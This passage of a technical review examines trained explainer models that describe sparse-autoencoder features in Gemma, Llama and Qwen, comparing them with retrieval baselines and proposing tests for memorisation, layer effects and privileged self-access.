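| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% (layer 7) | 18.7% (13) | 8.9% (17) | 3.9% (22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% (layer 9) | 29.4% (17) | 21.9% (22) | 11.2% (29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% (layer 16) | 39.4% (31) | 40.3% (40) | 24.5% (53) |

Agreement is much lower in the latest layer of every model. The 27B explainer's score there is about half its early-layer score, and the 1B explainer's is only a fifth. The slight rise between layers 31 and 40 of the 27B model could easily be due to chance at this sample size. Doubling the training data to 24,000 examples doesn't close the gap, raising the score at layer 53 only to 26.7%.

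Meng and colleagues suggest that late layers do worse because less computation remains after they insert the vector. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so a vector added after layer 16 passes through 45 more before the model writes its answer, while one added after layer 53 passes through only eight. The layers after the insertion point are also the only ones that training can change.

But each layer has its own autoencoder, so the features change along with the amount of remaining computation. Features from the layer-53 autoencoder may be harder to describe, or their reference descriptions may be worse. If late features mostly promote particular output tokens, a description based on activating texts could miss what they have in common. Agreement also falls on the 27B model's strictly filtered "gold standard" features, from 49.2% at layer 16 to 20.2% at layer 53. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that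 differences between autoencoders may explain part of the trend. They also trained each explainer only once.

The explainer from Li and colleagues could help separate these causes. It receives every vector at the start of the network, whichever layer the vector comes from, so the amount of remaining computation is always the same. If its judge score also fell for features from late layers, differences between the features or their references would be the more likely cause. Grouping the layers into four blocks would give a standard error of about two points per block, which is small enough to detect a decline close in size to the one in Gemma.

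These results don't show whether an explainer needs the layer number. Each Gemma explainer handles a single layer, so its prompt doesn't need to specify which.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

It would help to know first whether a direction really does change its meaning between layers. Li and colleagues define activation as an inner product with the residual stream, so they could measure the same vector's activation at any layer. For a vector $v$ and layers $\ell$ and $k$, the correlation over many texts $x$ and tokens $t$ is

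$$r_{\ell k}(v)=\mathrm{corr}_{x,t}\big(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\ \langle h_{k,t}(x),v\rangle\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$. If the correlation stays high over long distances, the direction responds to much the same things throughout the model, and a single description may be enough. If it falls quickly, the right description depends on the layer. This test needs no second autoencoder, so differences between dictionaries can't affect it.

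The next step is to train a classifier to predict a feature's layer from its decoder direction alone. Guessing among 31 layers would be right about 3% of the time. Accuracy near that level would count strongly against the second explanation. High accuracy would show that the direction contains information about the layer, but not that the explainer uses it.

The deciding experiment would remove this information from the vectors. Researchers could delete the components that distinguish one layer from another, then train a new classifier to confirm that its accuracy has fallen to chance. They would train four explainers, with original or altered vectors and with or without the layer number, and score their descriptions of the same held-out features. The two explanations predict different results:

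| Vectors | Layer number | If meanings are shared between layers | If the vector reveals its layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Given | Normal score | Normal score |
| Original | Absent | No change | No change |
| Altered | Given | Possibly lower | Possibly lower |
| Altered | Absent | Same as with the number | Lower than with the number |

Altering the vectors could also destroy some of their meaning, so the comparison between the last two rows matters most. Both explainers would receive the same altered vectors, but only one would also receive the layer number. If adding the number improved the descriptions, they must depend on layer information that the explainer normally gets from the vector.

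Both explanations may be partly right. A direction's meaning could stay the same for a few layers and then change, in which case an explainer would need only the feature's approximate depth. One could test this by repeating the experiment and giving the explainer the number of a block of layers instead of the exact layer.

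## Measuring what a trained explainer adds beyond retrieval

An explainer's advantage over retrieval depends on the pool of features retrieval can copy from. A fair comparison uses the better pool for each type of vector. For Llama, the better pool contains features from all layers when the vectors are held-out features, and features from the same layer when they are full activations or activation differences. The table compares retrieval from these pools with Llama-3.1-8B after Li and colleagues trained it to describe its own features.

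| Vectors described | Score | Trained explainer | Better retrieval pool | Lead | Lead over all-layer retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Judge | 76.2 | 58.5 (all layers) | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Features | Simulator | 45.1 | 33.7 (all layers) | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Full activations | Simulator | 49.7 | 40.7 (same layer) | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Activation differences | Simulator | 32.0 | 28.6 (same layer) | 3.4 | 13.5 |

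The explainer is ahead of retrieval in every row, but only narrowly on activation differences. That lead is 3.2 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, while the other leads are about ten standard errors or more. Against all-layer retrieval alone, the explainer would lead by 13.5 points on activation differences, four times its lead over the better retrieval pool.

For some other explainers, the choice of retrieval pool changes the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 29.9 on activation differences, which is 11.4 points above all-layer retrieval but only 1.3 above same-layer retrieval, a gap that could be due to chance. The best explainer based on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scores 20.6, slightly better than all-layer retrieval but eight points worse than same-layer retrieval.

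On full activations, SelfIE is a stronger baseline than either pool. It scores 43.3 without training, although that is the best of five attempts. Retrieval could probably do better by using the autoencoder's encoder. A full activation is a mixture of features, and the encoder estimates which ones are active and how strongly. The baseline could then copy the description of the most active feature instead of comparing the activation with every decoder direction. Because the explainer doesn't have the encoder, this version wouldn't estimate what memorisation could achieve, but it would show whether someone who already has the autoencoder needs an explainer.

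### Explainers built from other models

Li and colleagues trained several other models to describe the same Llama-3.1-8B features, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B with the same architecture and very similar training. *LoRA* trains a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them.

| Explainer | Features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
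|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Better retrieval pool | 58.5 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

Every explainer beats retrieval on held-out features. Qwen leads by 11.8 points, two thirds of Llama's lead. But Qwen scores about half as high as retrieval on full activations, and less than half as high on activation differences.

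The held-out features come from the same dictionaries as the training features, while the other two types of vector do not. Qwen seems to have learned which descriptions go with which parts of the feature space, without learning to interpret Llama's activations in general. Vector length may also have contributed to Qwen's drop, because full activations can be much longer than the decoder directions. If the vectors were not rescaled, Qwen would have received inputs on a scale absent from its training, a problem that does not affect retrieval. Rescaling every input to the same length would show how much of the drop comes from this.

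The 70B explainer beat retrieval on features by 5.4 points even when the matrices that convert Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for it started as random numbers. It needs one of these matrices for each layer because its own vectors have 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRA could make only limited changes to the random matrices. A random matrix of this shape roughly preserves angles, so similar features still produce similar inputs, but those inputs initially have no connection to anything the 70B model knows. The model had to learn from examples which inputs go with which descriptions.

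Copying a single neighbour's description gives a low estimate of what an explainer could achieve by interpolating between its training examples, so a small lead over retrieval on held-out features, perhaps five points, doesn't show that the explainer can interpret unfamiliar directions.

### Explainers for Gemma

With Gemma 2 9B as the model under study, same-layer retrieval gets a judge score of 33.1, slightly above all-layer retrieval. These are the explainers' results:

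| Explainer | Judge score | Lead over same-layer retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.1 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 1.4 |

The Llama explainer's lead is only 1.2 standard errors, so its training may have given it no advantage over copying. Qwen has a clear lead on Llama features, but the Llama explainer's result means that a model from another family can't be relied on to beat retrieval, even on held-out features.

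The instruction-tuned version of Gemma beats the original by 13.7 points, although the features come from the original. Among the Llama explainers, instruction tuning made no clear difference to the judge score. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gave Gemma useful abilities that outweighed any loss of similarity to the model under study. The Gemma results don't include simulator scores, full activations or activation differences, so they can't show whether the advantage extends beyond held-out features.

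### Results with less training data

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on smaller sets of features and gave retrieval the same reduced sets. They summarise the results as percentages of each method's own final score. With 1,024 features per layer, Llama reaches 71% of its final judge score, both versions of retrieval reach 55% of theirs, and Qwen reaches 35%. Multiplying by the final scores gives figures that can be compared directly:

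| Method | Share of own final score | Final score | Score with 1,024 features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 76.2 | 54 |
| All-layer retrieval | 55% | 58.5 | 32 |
| Same-layer retrieval | 55% | 53.9 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 70.3 | 25 |

With the small training set, Llama leads all-layer retrieval by 22 points, although the percentages make the lead look like 16. The lead falls to 17.7 points with the full training set, so extra data helps retrieval slightly more than it helps Llama. Qwen is seven points behind all-layer retrieval with the small training set and nearly 12 ahead with the full one, so whether training Qwen is better than retrieval depends on how many descriptions are available.

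A method can also reach a high percentage of its own final score without ever improving. SelfIE doesn't use training data, so it would be at 100% from the start. The percentages are also measured from zero, although a generic description earns some partial credit. If a constant answer scored 15, Llama would have made 64% of its possible improvement over that answer with the small training set, and all-layer retrieval only 40%.

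The paper's claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than retrieval holds for same-layer retrieval, which needs 131,022 features per layer to match the score of 54 that Llama reaches with 1,024. But all-layer retrieval reaches 58.5 with the full training set. Llama gains about 22 points over the seven doublings from 1,024 features per layer to the full set, or about three per doubling. At that rate, it would need roughly 2,600 features per layer to match all-layer retrieval, which would make it about 50 times more data-efficient than that baseline. The true figure may be higher because Llama's early gains are probably faster than average.

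The small training set also removes most near-duplicates. If a test feature has one close copy in the full training set, the small set has only a 0.8% chance of including it. With ten close copies, the chance of including any of them is about 8%. Llama's score of 54 must therefore come mostly from something other than recalling a near-duplicate. That score is better evidence of generalisation than its final score of 76.2, which it reached with nearly all the near-duplicates available.

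Most of SAEVerbalizer's early improvement can't come from close copies either. Training on 1,500 examples raised its agreement with the references from 1.6% to 36.4%, but those examples cover only about 0.6% of a dictionary with 262,000 features. The judge is so lenient, though, that a generic answer might account for part of the gain. Running retrieval and a constant answer on the same 1,500 examples would show how much.

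### Learning the style of a description

A trained explainer can also improve just by learning what descriptions usually look like. The adapters that Pepper and colleagues trained show how much this matters, because the language model itself stays the same. For a feature's vector $h$, their small adapter is

$$f(h)=\alpha h+b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number that scales the vector and $b$ is a *bias*, a vector that is the same for every feature. They measured the loss on held-out Llama Scope features, which is lower when the model gives the reference description a higher probability. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

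| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Held-out loss | Equivalent choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 126 |
| Scale | 1 | 4.54 | 94 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 6.0 |
| Scale, bias and a limited matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 5.7 |

Adding the bias lowers the loss by 2.76, about 85% of the total improvement from no adapter to the best one. The bias contains no information about any particular feature. When Pepper and colleagues gave a trained adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training data. Adapters trained on descriptions in capital letters made the model write in capitals, but the content still matched the feature.

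A large drop in loss is clearly poor evidence that an explainer has learned to read vectors. But this doesn't mean that 85% of what an explainer learns is style. The small adapter also has a much higher hit rate than untrained SelfIE, which a change in style alone is unlikely to explain. The bias may help the model recognise that it should interpret the vector at all.

This makes retrieval a better control than SelfIE, since it copies the style of the training data along with the descriptions.

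### When an adapter becomes a lookup table

The full matrix memorises its training features, and Pepper and colleagues found that stopping training early didn't fix this. After one pass through the data, the full matrix already had a higher held-out loss (1.69) than the adapter with the limited matrix (1.66).

A little linear algebra shows how a matrix can act as a lookup table. Given up to 4,096 vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix $W$ will send each vector $h_i$ to any chosen output $z_i$:

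$$W h_i = z_i$$

The matrix could therefore learn a separate output for each of thousands of features without learning a general rule that connects directions to meanings. With tens of thousands of features, it couldn't do this for all of them, but it could still fit many closely.

The same matrix works well on vectors for Wikipedia topics. These vectors lie mostly within about 200 dimensions, so the matrix can set only about 200 outputs independently, and training must find a rule that works for nearly 50,000 topics. Pepper and colleagues checked whether the number of descriptions per vector could instead explain the difference between topics and autoencoder features. The full matrix still overfitted when each feature had six descriptions, and its held-out loss on topics kept falling when each topic had only one.

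Memorisation hurts performance more when the adapter is applied to a different type of vector from those it was trained on. After training on Wikipedia topics, the full-matrix adapter identified 93.7% of held-out topics, against 79.4% for the small adapter. On Llama Scope features, however, the full-matrix adapter's descriptions produced activating texts only 22.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the small adapter and 30.1% for untrained SelfIE, which uses no adapter.

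Qwen's results have the same pattern. Li and colleagues list Qwen among the explainers that learn a conversion matrix for each layer, although an appendix says its vectors are the same length as Llama's. If Qwen did use these matrices, all 31 together would contain about 520 million numbers, and each would be as flexible as the full matrix that memorised Llama Scope features.

The Llama explainer could have memorised many examples, since full training can change all eight billion of its weights. LoRA trains far fewer weights and gets almost the same judge score, which is weak evidence that the explainer doesn't depend on memorising its examples. A direct test would swap the descriptions of a few hundred training features before training. An explainer that reproduced the swapped descriptions would have to be memorising, because nothing in their feature vectors supports them.

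### What the results say about privileged access

Li and colleagues propose that models have *privileged access* to their own internals. By this they mean that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. (The explainer is a separately trained copy, so even "self-explanation" involves two slightly different models.)

A lead over retrieval can't establish privileged access, because Qwen also beats retrieval on Llama's features. It shows only that training taught the explainer to do better than copying from one neighbour. Testing for privileged access requires comparing explainers, and the gap between them depends on the type of vector. Llama is 5.9 points ahead of Qwen on held-out features, but 28.6 points ahead on full activations and 19.7 on activation differences.

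The comparison doesn't show that a model explains itself better than its close relatives do. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both have slightly higher judge scores than Llama-3.1-8B, though the differences could be due to chance. According to the text of the November version, the Instruct model was consistently three to five points behind, but in that version's table it ranks first on the judge score and is two to three points behind on the other measures. For Gemma, the instruction-tuned relative is far better than the original.

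The successful explainers may have only a coordinate system in common. Li and colleagues used inner products to compare the explainers' activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B on the same text. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model after conversion, and 0.1% for Qwen. The explainers' scores generally rose with similarity. But the axes of a residual stream are arbitrary, so two separately trained models could represent the same information and still have a similarity near zero. Qwen's low similarity shows that its vectors use different coordinates, but it isn't evidence about whether Qwen has the relevant concepts.

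The 70B model's results support this explanation. For its second version, Li and colleagues trained the conversion matrices in advance to turn Llama-3.1-8B's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text. This raised its judge score from 63.9 to 74.1 and nearly tripled its score on full activations. With a good enough translation, another model can recover much of the advantage that a model has in reading its own vectors. The 70B model was still well behind on full activations, so there may be an advantage that translation can't remove, although the translation was also imperfect.

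One could test whether familiar coordinates explain the Llama explainer's advantage over Qwen by randomly rotating Llama's vectors before giving them to the Llama explainer, along with a trainable matrix to undo the rotation. The explainer would still be a copy of the model under study, but it would have to learn the coordinates from examples, as Qwen does. If its scores fell to Qwen's level, familiar coordinates would be enough to explain the advantage. One could also give Qwen a pre-trained conversion and see whether its scores rise.

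### Privileged access in other tasks

The other two tasks that Li and colleagues tested suggest that a model's advantage doesn't come only from reading vectors. In the first, predicting the effect of a replaced activation, each model also explained the other. The table shows the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Model under study | Explains itself | Explains itself without the vector | Other model explains it, with the vector |
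|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |

Each model explains itself better than the other model can, even when only the other model receives the vector. At least half of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the vector. The most likely source is that the explainer began as a copy of the model under study, so it already tends to complete the sentence the same way.

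In the second task, the explainer predicts whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen's predictions exactly matched the instruction-tuned Llama's results 33.1% of the time, while Llama's predictions matched its own results only 18.2% of the time. This contradicts the hypothesis as stated. Li and colleagues note that each explainer did better on itself than on the other model, and conclude that a general gap in ability can outweigh privileged access. That is possible, but Qwen's answers might also just be easier to predict.

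The results support the narrower claim that an explainer needs less data, and generalizes better to new types of vector, when it starts with a representation similar to that of the model under study. This is useful for choosing an explainer, whether or not the effect involves anything special about a model examining itself.

### Near and distant features

Retrieval works only if features with similar vectors have similar descriptions. When testing SAEExplainer, He and colleagues examined features with dissimilar vectors. They compared every pair of 2,000 held-out features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, about two million pairs in all, and called the 10% with the lowest cosine similarity *vector-distant*. Then they counted how many of those pairs were also among the 10% of pairs whose descriptions were most similar in meaning.

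This happened for 15.9% of vector-distant pairs with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% with descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. In one pair, the default descriptions were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer distinguished the two features more clearly, describing one as HTML and CSS elements and the other as code for setting up databases.

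If the similarity of descriptions were unrelated to the similarity of vectors, the figure would be 10%, assuming the cut-off was calculated separately for each source of descriptions. Neuronpedia's descriptions are therefore more alike for pairs with distant vectors than for pairs in general. One possible reason is that the lowest cosines are negative. Unrelated features have cosines near zero, while features that point partly in opposite directions may represent contrasting things within one subject. Similar descriptions could be accurate for two such features, so a lower figure isn't always better.

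Pairs of features with nearby vectors matter more for retrieval, but the paper gives only one example. SAEExplainer described one feature as the verb "has" and its neighbour as the verb "have" in various forms. Neuronpedia described them as "Phrases indicating possession or ownership" and "Instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts". Copying either description to the other feature would be roughly right but would lose the distinction between the two words. Repeating the count for the 10% of pairs with the highest cosine similarity would show how often copying can work.

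These comparisons use held-out features from the same dictionary as the training features, so they don't show how SAEExplainer performs far from its training data. In this layer, He and colleagues used 20,000 of the dictionary's 32,768 features for the first stage of training and another 10,000 for the later rounds. A test feature's nearest neighbour in the dictionary was therefore in the training data more than nine times out of ten.

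SAEExplainer's first stage uses only Neuronpedia's descriptions, so it is the natural stage to compare with a retrieval baseline that copies those descriptions. The later rounds add information from activations, and the first of them alone raised the input score by 20 points. If the finished explainer is compared with retrieval, the retrieval pool should also contain the winning candidates for the 10,000 later features. Otherwise, retrieval would copy worse descriptions than the explainer learned from.

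### Features from another dictionary

SAEVerbalizer's agreement with the references was 12 points higher on an unfamiliar dictionary of 65,000 features than on the larger one it had trained on, so what it learned wasn't specific to one dictionary. But this test may not rule out recall, and the score may be higher because the smaller dictionary has easier features.

The two dictionaries also cover the same layer, so they probably share many near-duplicate features, and retrieval could copy descriptions from one to the other just as easily. If retrieval's agreement also rose by 12 points, the result would reflect the test features more than the explainer.

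Pepper and colleagues give better evidence, because their small adapter has too few trainable parameters to store many examples. After training on Llama Scope features, it had a hit rate of 52.1% on features from Goodfire's autoencoder, compared with 36.4% for untrained SelfIE. A larger adapter with the same training reached 42.1%. The two adapters differed by less than two points on Llama Scope, so the larger one had learned more that applied only to the dictionary it was trained on.

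They also trained the small adapter on different amounts of Goodfire data. Its hit rates on Goodfire and Llama Scope features rose together, and gains slowed after 20,000 to 30,000 examples. The small training set that took the Llama explainer to a judge score of 54 was close to that size, with 31,744 examples. A few tens of thousands of examples may be enough to learn most of the general relationship between vectors and descriptions.

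### Reporting scores by distance

Researchers should report each method's average score and also break the scores down by the test feature's cosine similarity to its nearest training feature. With 1,550 test features split into five equal groups, each group would have 310, and the trained explainer's lead over retrieval in each group would have a standard error of about three points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 20-point lead from a five-point one.

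Retrieval's score should fall as a feature's nearest neighbour gets further away. If the explainer's score falls at the same rate, the explainer probably depends on the feature's neighbours too, perhaps by combining several of them.

Isolated features may be harder to describe for other reasons, such as being rarely active or having worse reference descriptions. A falling score could then reflect these problems instead of the features' distance from the training data.

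Training a second explainer on a random half of the data would separate these causes. About half of the test features, chosen at random, would lose their nearest neighbour from the training set. If the explainer's score dropped much more on these features than on the rest, that would show it had relied on the neighbours. With about 775 features in each group, the comparison would have a standard error of about two points. The full training set should contain features from every layer, since the nearest neighbour may be one layer away.

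It would also help to count how many of the explainer's descriptions appear word for word in the training data, as the image captioning researchers did, and how many match the nearest neighbour's description. This requires only a search through existing descriptions, with no new training or judging.
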